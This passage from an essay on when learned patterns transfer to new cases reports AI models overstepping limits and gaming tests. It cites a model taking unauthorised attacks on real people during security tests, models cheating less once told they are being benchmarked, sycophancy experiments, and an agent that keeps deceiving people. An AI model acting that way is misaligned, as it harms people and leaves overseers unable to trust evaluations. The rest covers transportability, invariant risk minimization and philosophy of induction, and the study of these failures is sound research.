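In the second row, the agent that always agrees has learned only from agreeing answers, and its belief is exactly right for those. Its error is overextension, because it applies the belief to corrections as well. A validation test on its own past conversations would find no error. If it corrected users in one conversation out of ten, b would be 0.56 and it would still prefer to agree. But it would then predict 44% approval for corrections that actually receive 80%, and anyone who checked corrections separately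 from agreeing answers would notice. The belief would then be incorrect for some of the cases it was learned from.

Some traps of this kind persist without confirming evidence. Xu and colleagues also consider an agent that cannot believe the risk of getting caught in a deception is above some limit. If the limit is 20% and the true risk is 60%, the agent's forecasts look wrong to everyone else from the start, but it can go on deceiving people however often they catch it.

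To test the theory, the researchers ran language models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. They tried 100 combinations of the two approval rates and gave each model 50 turns, with its ten most recent results in the prompt. As predicted, the models reliably settled on honesty only when the approval rate was high for corrections and low for agreement. When both rates were high, the results varied widely, and when both were low, the models tended to switch back and forth.

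The researchers take this as confirmation that the models hold misspecified beliefs, but a simpler explanation also fits much of the behavior. A learner that repeats whatever was just approved and switches after disapproval would stick with either answer when both are usually approved, and alternate when neither is. The experiment also changed only the prompt and did not train the models, so it is weak evidence about how sycophancy arises in training. These results cannot show whether real sycophantic models hold an incorrect belief, a valid one applied too broadly, or no such belief.

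### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in use because it detects when it is being tested. Developers then learn little from tests about its behaviour elsewhere, however many cases the tests include.

In July 2026, AI models took unauthorised actions against real people during security tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published in October, examined the causes. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a follow-up with eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident, attempted an out-of-bounds attack in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs, respectively.

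The later models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting a test, and the published evidence does not show whether their good behaviour extends to real use. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do in reality.

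Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for testing its behaviour. When the researchers reconstructed the original incident and questioned Mythos 5 separately, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. A test made up of such questions would have given a result that was much too favourable.

A more direct method is to change only whether the model is told about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On that task, the 7% is accurate for runs with the extra line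 but far too low for runs without it, so using it as a general estimate would be overextension.

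## What can justify relying on a pattern in new cases

A test measures only the cases it includes, so people who rely on a pattern in other cases need another reason to expect it to hold. They may know the mechanism behind the pattern, have seen it stay the same across varied sources, know facts about the subject that make it likely to continue, or have independent evidence that the model describes its subject.

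### Carrying an effect to a new population

Suppose a trial in one town finds that an exercise programme raises a fitness score by 10 points in young people and 30 in old people. In this town 80% of people are young, so the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 14 points. In a second town only 30% are young. If the programme has the same effect within each age group there, its average effect will be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30, or 24 points. The second town then needs only a census of its age groups, not a new trial.

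Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, developed a general theory of such transfers, which they call transportability. In its notation, the calculation above is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where x is the programme, y the fitness score and z the age group, and the star marks the second town. The expression do(x) means that someone assigns people to the programme, as in a trial, instead of observing who joins.

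Choosing which variable to weight by requires knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose the trial had recorded reading ability instead of age. If 10% of the young and 60% of the old in the first town read poorly, the effect averages 22 points among poor readers and 12 among good ones. A third town has the same mix of ages, but half its people read poorly because its schools were worse. Reweighting by reading ability predicts an effect of 17 points there. The true effect is still 14, because reading ability doesn't influence how people respond to exercise, so the researchers should have used the original figure unchanged. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) covers both situations, as well as one in which the populations differ in an intermediate step, such as how many sessions participants attend.

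To choose the right formula, researchers draw a selection diagram. Its arrows show what affects what, and extra marks show which variables may arise differently in the two populations. With Pearl and Bareinboim's procedures, researchers can use the diagram alone to determine, before collecting data, whether they can work out the effect in the new population and what they would have to measure. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) presents an algorithm that finds a formula whenever the diagram allows one.

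The method's weak point is that the diagram may lack a mark for a real difference between the populations. In the example with two towns, a diagram with a mark only on age assumes that the programme has the same effect within each age group in both places. Suppose that most old people in the second town already exercise, so the programme gives them 12 points instead of 30. The true average is then 11.4, and the formula's answer of 24 is much further off than the unadjusted 14. The error can't be detected from the census. A small trial among old people in the second town would reveal it, but the calculation was meant to avoid a trial there.

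It is hard to draw a causal diagram for a chest X-ray. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) consider it awkward to assume a meaningful one when the observed variables are pixels, since causes operate between things in the world, not between pixel values. They proposed looking directly for patterns that stay the same when the source of the data changes.

### Stability across varied sources

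Developers usually pool and shuffle their data before training. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this destroys useful information. For example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country might stand on grass, and 90% in another. Shuffling the photos together hides the fact that the link between cows and grass varies by country, while the shape of cows stays much the same.

Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), keeps the sources separate. It treats a network as a representation Φ followed by a last layer w. Ordinary training minimizes the total loss over all sources. IRM adds the condition that the same last layer must be the best one for every source separately:

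minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing Rₑ(w∘Φ) for each source e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in source e. Grass violates the condition because the weight it deserves differs between the two countries. Checking the condition exactly takes too much computation, so the practical version uses a penalty. For each source, the software measures how fast the loss would change if someone scaled all the network's scores slightly up or down. If scaling would help in some source, the scores are not yet the best for it.

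Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They reversed the labels of a quarter of the images, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured every image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training source, 90% in the other and 10% in the test source.

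| Training method | Accuracy on training sources | Accuracy on the new source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network with ordinary training relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link reversed. With IRM, accuracy was about 17 points lower on the training sources and 50 points higher on the new one.

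IRM could detect the problem only because colour was more reliable in one training source than in the other. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both, IRM would have had no basis for discarding it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same objection more generally, noting that a spurious feature can look invariant if the sources do not vary the right factors. A network that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs might therefore pass a test for invariance if the tubes were equally predictive in every source.

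The mathematical guarantee is also narrow. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a pattern that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training sources is invariant across all the sources their theory covers. With 100 inputs and a representation that keeps 10 independent features, "enough" means about 100 sources. They could not prove a similar result for neural networks, but two sources were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the digit experiment so that colour was the stable feature and shape the misleading one. The abstract problem is the same, but the practical version of IRM failed most clearly on this reversed experiment, so part of the original success may have come from how the network processed shape and colour.

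### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two members of the IRM team, then ran a much larger comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tested ordinary training, IRM and seven other methods on seven collections of images, each with several sources. One collection, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers held out one source at a time and trained on the rest. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

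With each method tuned on held-out cases from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on new sources and IRM averaged 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point.

IRM lost its advantage even on the coloured digits, averaging 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training. (These averages are not comparable with the table above, because each source took a turn as the new one.) IRM was clearly better, at 70.2% against 58.5%, only when both methods were tuned on cases from the new source, which a developer would not have. The choice of tuning data probably matters because someone has to decide how heavily to weight IRM's penalty. Colour predicts well in the training sources, so validation on those sources favours a weight that lets the network use colour.

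This result is strong evidence about training methods but weaker evidence about the problem IRM was meant to solve, because six of the seven collections hardly test that problem. Their sources differ in how the images look, but probably not in which label goes with an image. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also suspect that ordinary training did well partly because they used a larger network and cropped or recoloured copies of the images, which teach a network to ignore some differences. They conclude that every method, including ordinary training, depends on an "untestable" assumption about how new sources relate to old ones.

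IRM has not done better in later work. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best newer method, which also changes the network's design. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes ordinary training as hard to beat and cites a 2024 analysis of methods that see only the new input itself. That analysis concluded that, under common assumptions, none of these methods can fundamentally improve on ordinary training, for instance in worst-case error.

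The benchmarks may also no longer be good tests. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), their sources are not well separated, and they are too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because the models saw some of the images in training. But *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, including satellite images and tissue slides, on which accuracy still drops substantially even for methods that excel on artificial tasks.

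These results concern automatic searches for stable patterns, and they do not weaken the ordinary reason for trusting a pattern that has held at ten very different hospitals more than one that has held at a single hospital. Lopez-Paz (2026) still argues in *Against All Likelihood* that invariance is a better sign of truth than a close fit to the data. For example, a network that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly may still fail on four-digit ones, because nothing in its training determined what it does with longer numbers.

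Lopez-Paz uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that objective facts stay the same under all admissible transformations, meaning changes of viewpoint or circumstance that should make no difference. It is hard to decide which changes are admissible. Lopez-Paz quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner on a falling body, whose motion depends on its initial position and velocity but not on the lighting. Wigner thought it "by no means a trivial problem" to work out which conditions matter. Physicists worked this out by studying falling bodies.

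### Facts about the subject

A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C can conclude that all bismuth does. If a few samples of wax melt at 91 °C, the chemist can conclude very little about other wax, although the inference has the same form. The philosopher John Norton uses these examples to argue for his material theory of induction, which holds that facts about the subject justify an inductive inference and that no universal rule does. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

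On this view, chemistry justifies the expectation that the next emerald will be green, rather than the entrenchment of the word "green". The theory also helps explain why some medical models transfer badly. Like "wax", "sepsis" in hospital records can refer to different things, because a billing code and a clinical definition pick out different groups of patients. Adding a million records from one hospital would not show that a model works at another, just as melting more samples of one wax would not show how other waxes melt.

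Critics object that Norton has only moved the problem. Chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform, and by Norton's own account that induction needed further facts to justify it. The chain of facts must either go on forever or return to its starting point. Norton replies that the facts support one another like the stones of an arch, with no single stone beneath all the others. This answers the objection that such a structure is impossible, but false beliefs can also support one another, so the facts are convincing only if independent observations support many of them.

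In practice, developers can build a network without knowing any of these facts. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that developers build machine learning models mostly without regard to the theories of the field where people use them. For example, developers use the same DenseNet design for everyday photographs and chest X-rays. The methods therefore move easily between fields, but someone who knows radiology has to supply the facts that justify relying on the result.

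### Evidence that links a model to its subject

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks whether people can learn about the world from a model whose workings they do not understand, and starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent two groups of residents, and a coin moves to a free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds, the two kinds occupy separate parts of the board.

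Schelling's checkerboard model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. To learn whether it did arise that way in a real city, researchers have to find out why people there moved. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and knowing how every coin moved on the board would not reduce it. Years after Schelling introduced the model, researchers found limited evidence that preferences do contribute to segregation.

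Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally hard to understand. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link uncertainty is low. The network learned mostly from photographs of white skin and is unreliable on other skin. Sullivan treats this as a limit on the network's scope rather than a reason to reject it.

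Another network predicts future illnesses from patients' records. It did well on schizophrenia and severe diabetes but had trouble with diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that a patient was tested indicates little about their health. This suggests that some of the network's other predictions depend on doctors' decisions to order tests.

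The remaining network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it distinguished them correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers said this supported a theory about the effects of prenatal hormones. But they also noted that the network responded to grooming and to conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan considers the link uncertainty vast despite the high accuracy.

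How much evidence is enough depends on the standards of the field. For the network that reads patients' records, Sullivan suggests clinical trials, long-term studies and further statistical models.

One could object that such evidence concerns the subject and doesn't show what the network relies on. Dermatology shows that photographs of moles contain signs of cancer, but a network might still rely on a ruler or a pen mark that doctors had placed beside the suspicious moles. Sullivan's later work partly answers this objection by counting the high-level features that a model relies on among the things that matter. To identify those features, however, researchers must experiment on the model itself, for example by swapping the left-right markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

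Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, a reply in *Synthese*, rejects the comparison with Schelling's board. Sullivan regards machine learning models as highly idealized toy models, a view that Sullivan also defends in *Do ML models represent their targets?* Jensen argues that they are better understood as phenomenological models, which are grounded in observations but leave the underlying causes open. Kepler's ellipse was a model of this kind before Newton explained it. According to Jensen, the obstacle to understanding is mechanism uncertainty, which means that researchers do not know which causal mechanisms produce the dependencies a network has found. Jensen also thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain and so leads people to expect too much of them.

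Jensen's comparison points to a real difference, since the records came from real patients, while Schelling's coins did not come from data about any city. But a dependency found in real observations, such as the one between hospital markers and pneumonia, may still have nothing to do with the subject. People have to look outside the model to resolve this uncertainty, whether they call it uncertainty about the link or about the mechanism.

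Knowing why a pattern holds can help show where it will fail. Astronomers could predict planets' positions from Kepler's ellipses for decades without knowing what caused the orbits to have that shape, but they needed Newton's law of gravitation to know where those predictions would be wrong.

### Matching the repair to the failure

Each kind of support can reveal both incorrect and overextended patterns, but through different findings.

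| Kind of support | Finding that suggests an incorrect pattern | Finding that suggests an overextended pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The relation exists only because of how people chose or recorded the cases | The mechanism depends on a condition that differs in the new cases |
| Stability | The relation changes when only the method of collection changes | The relation changes when conditions in the world change |
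| Facts about the subject | The training cases were already a mixture of unlike things | The training cases were alike, but the new ones are of another kind |
| Independent evidence | Studies find that the feature has no connection with the subject | Studies confirm the connection for only some of the population |

If developers know which condition limits a true pattern and can record it, they should add it as a feature, as with education in the West Virginia employment model. Adding a feature is less likely to fix a shortcut, because the network can still use the hospital's marker.

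New data can remove a shortcut or extend a true pattern to new cases. Balancing the pneumonia rates in data from two hospitals removed a shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a small set of them, rather than hope that a network can learn the task from photographs.

IRM does not distinguish between the two failures because it discards any relation that varies between sources, even a true one that varies because conditions differ. Arjovsky and colleagues give an extreme example in which y = x² and the model can only multiply x by a constant. The only invariant rule then does not use x, although x is the sole cause of y. The developers should keep x and let the model fit a curve.

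When people know where a true pattern stops holding but not what replaces it, the right fix is to state which cases the pattern covers. For example, the mole classifier could stay in use for white skin while its developers collect images of other skin tones. Limiting the scope would not make the face classifier good evidence about hormones, because its pattern does not support the hormone theory for any group of people.

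When nobody can tell whether a case falls within the scope, the model can abstain. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) mentions models that decline to predict when their uncertainty exceeds a set level, and the area of applicability provides a similar cut-off based on distance. Neither protects against a shortcut such as a familiar hospital marker. People must also handle the cases the model declines. If a network declines a fifth of a hospital's films, the hospital needs enough radiologists to read them.
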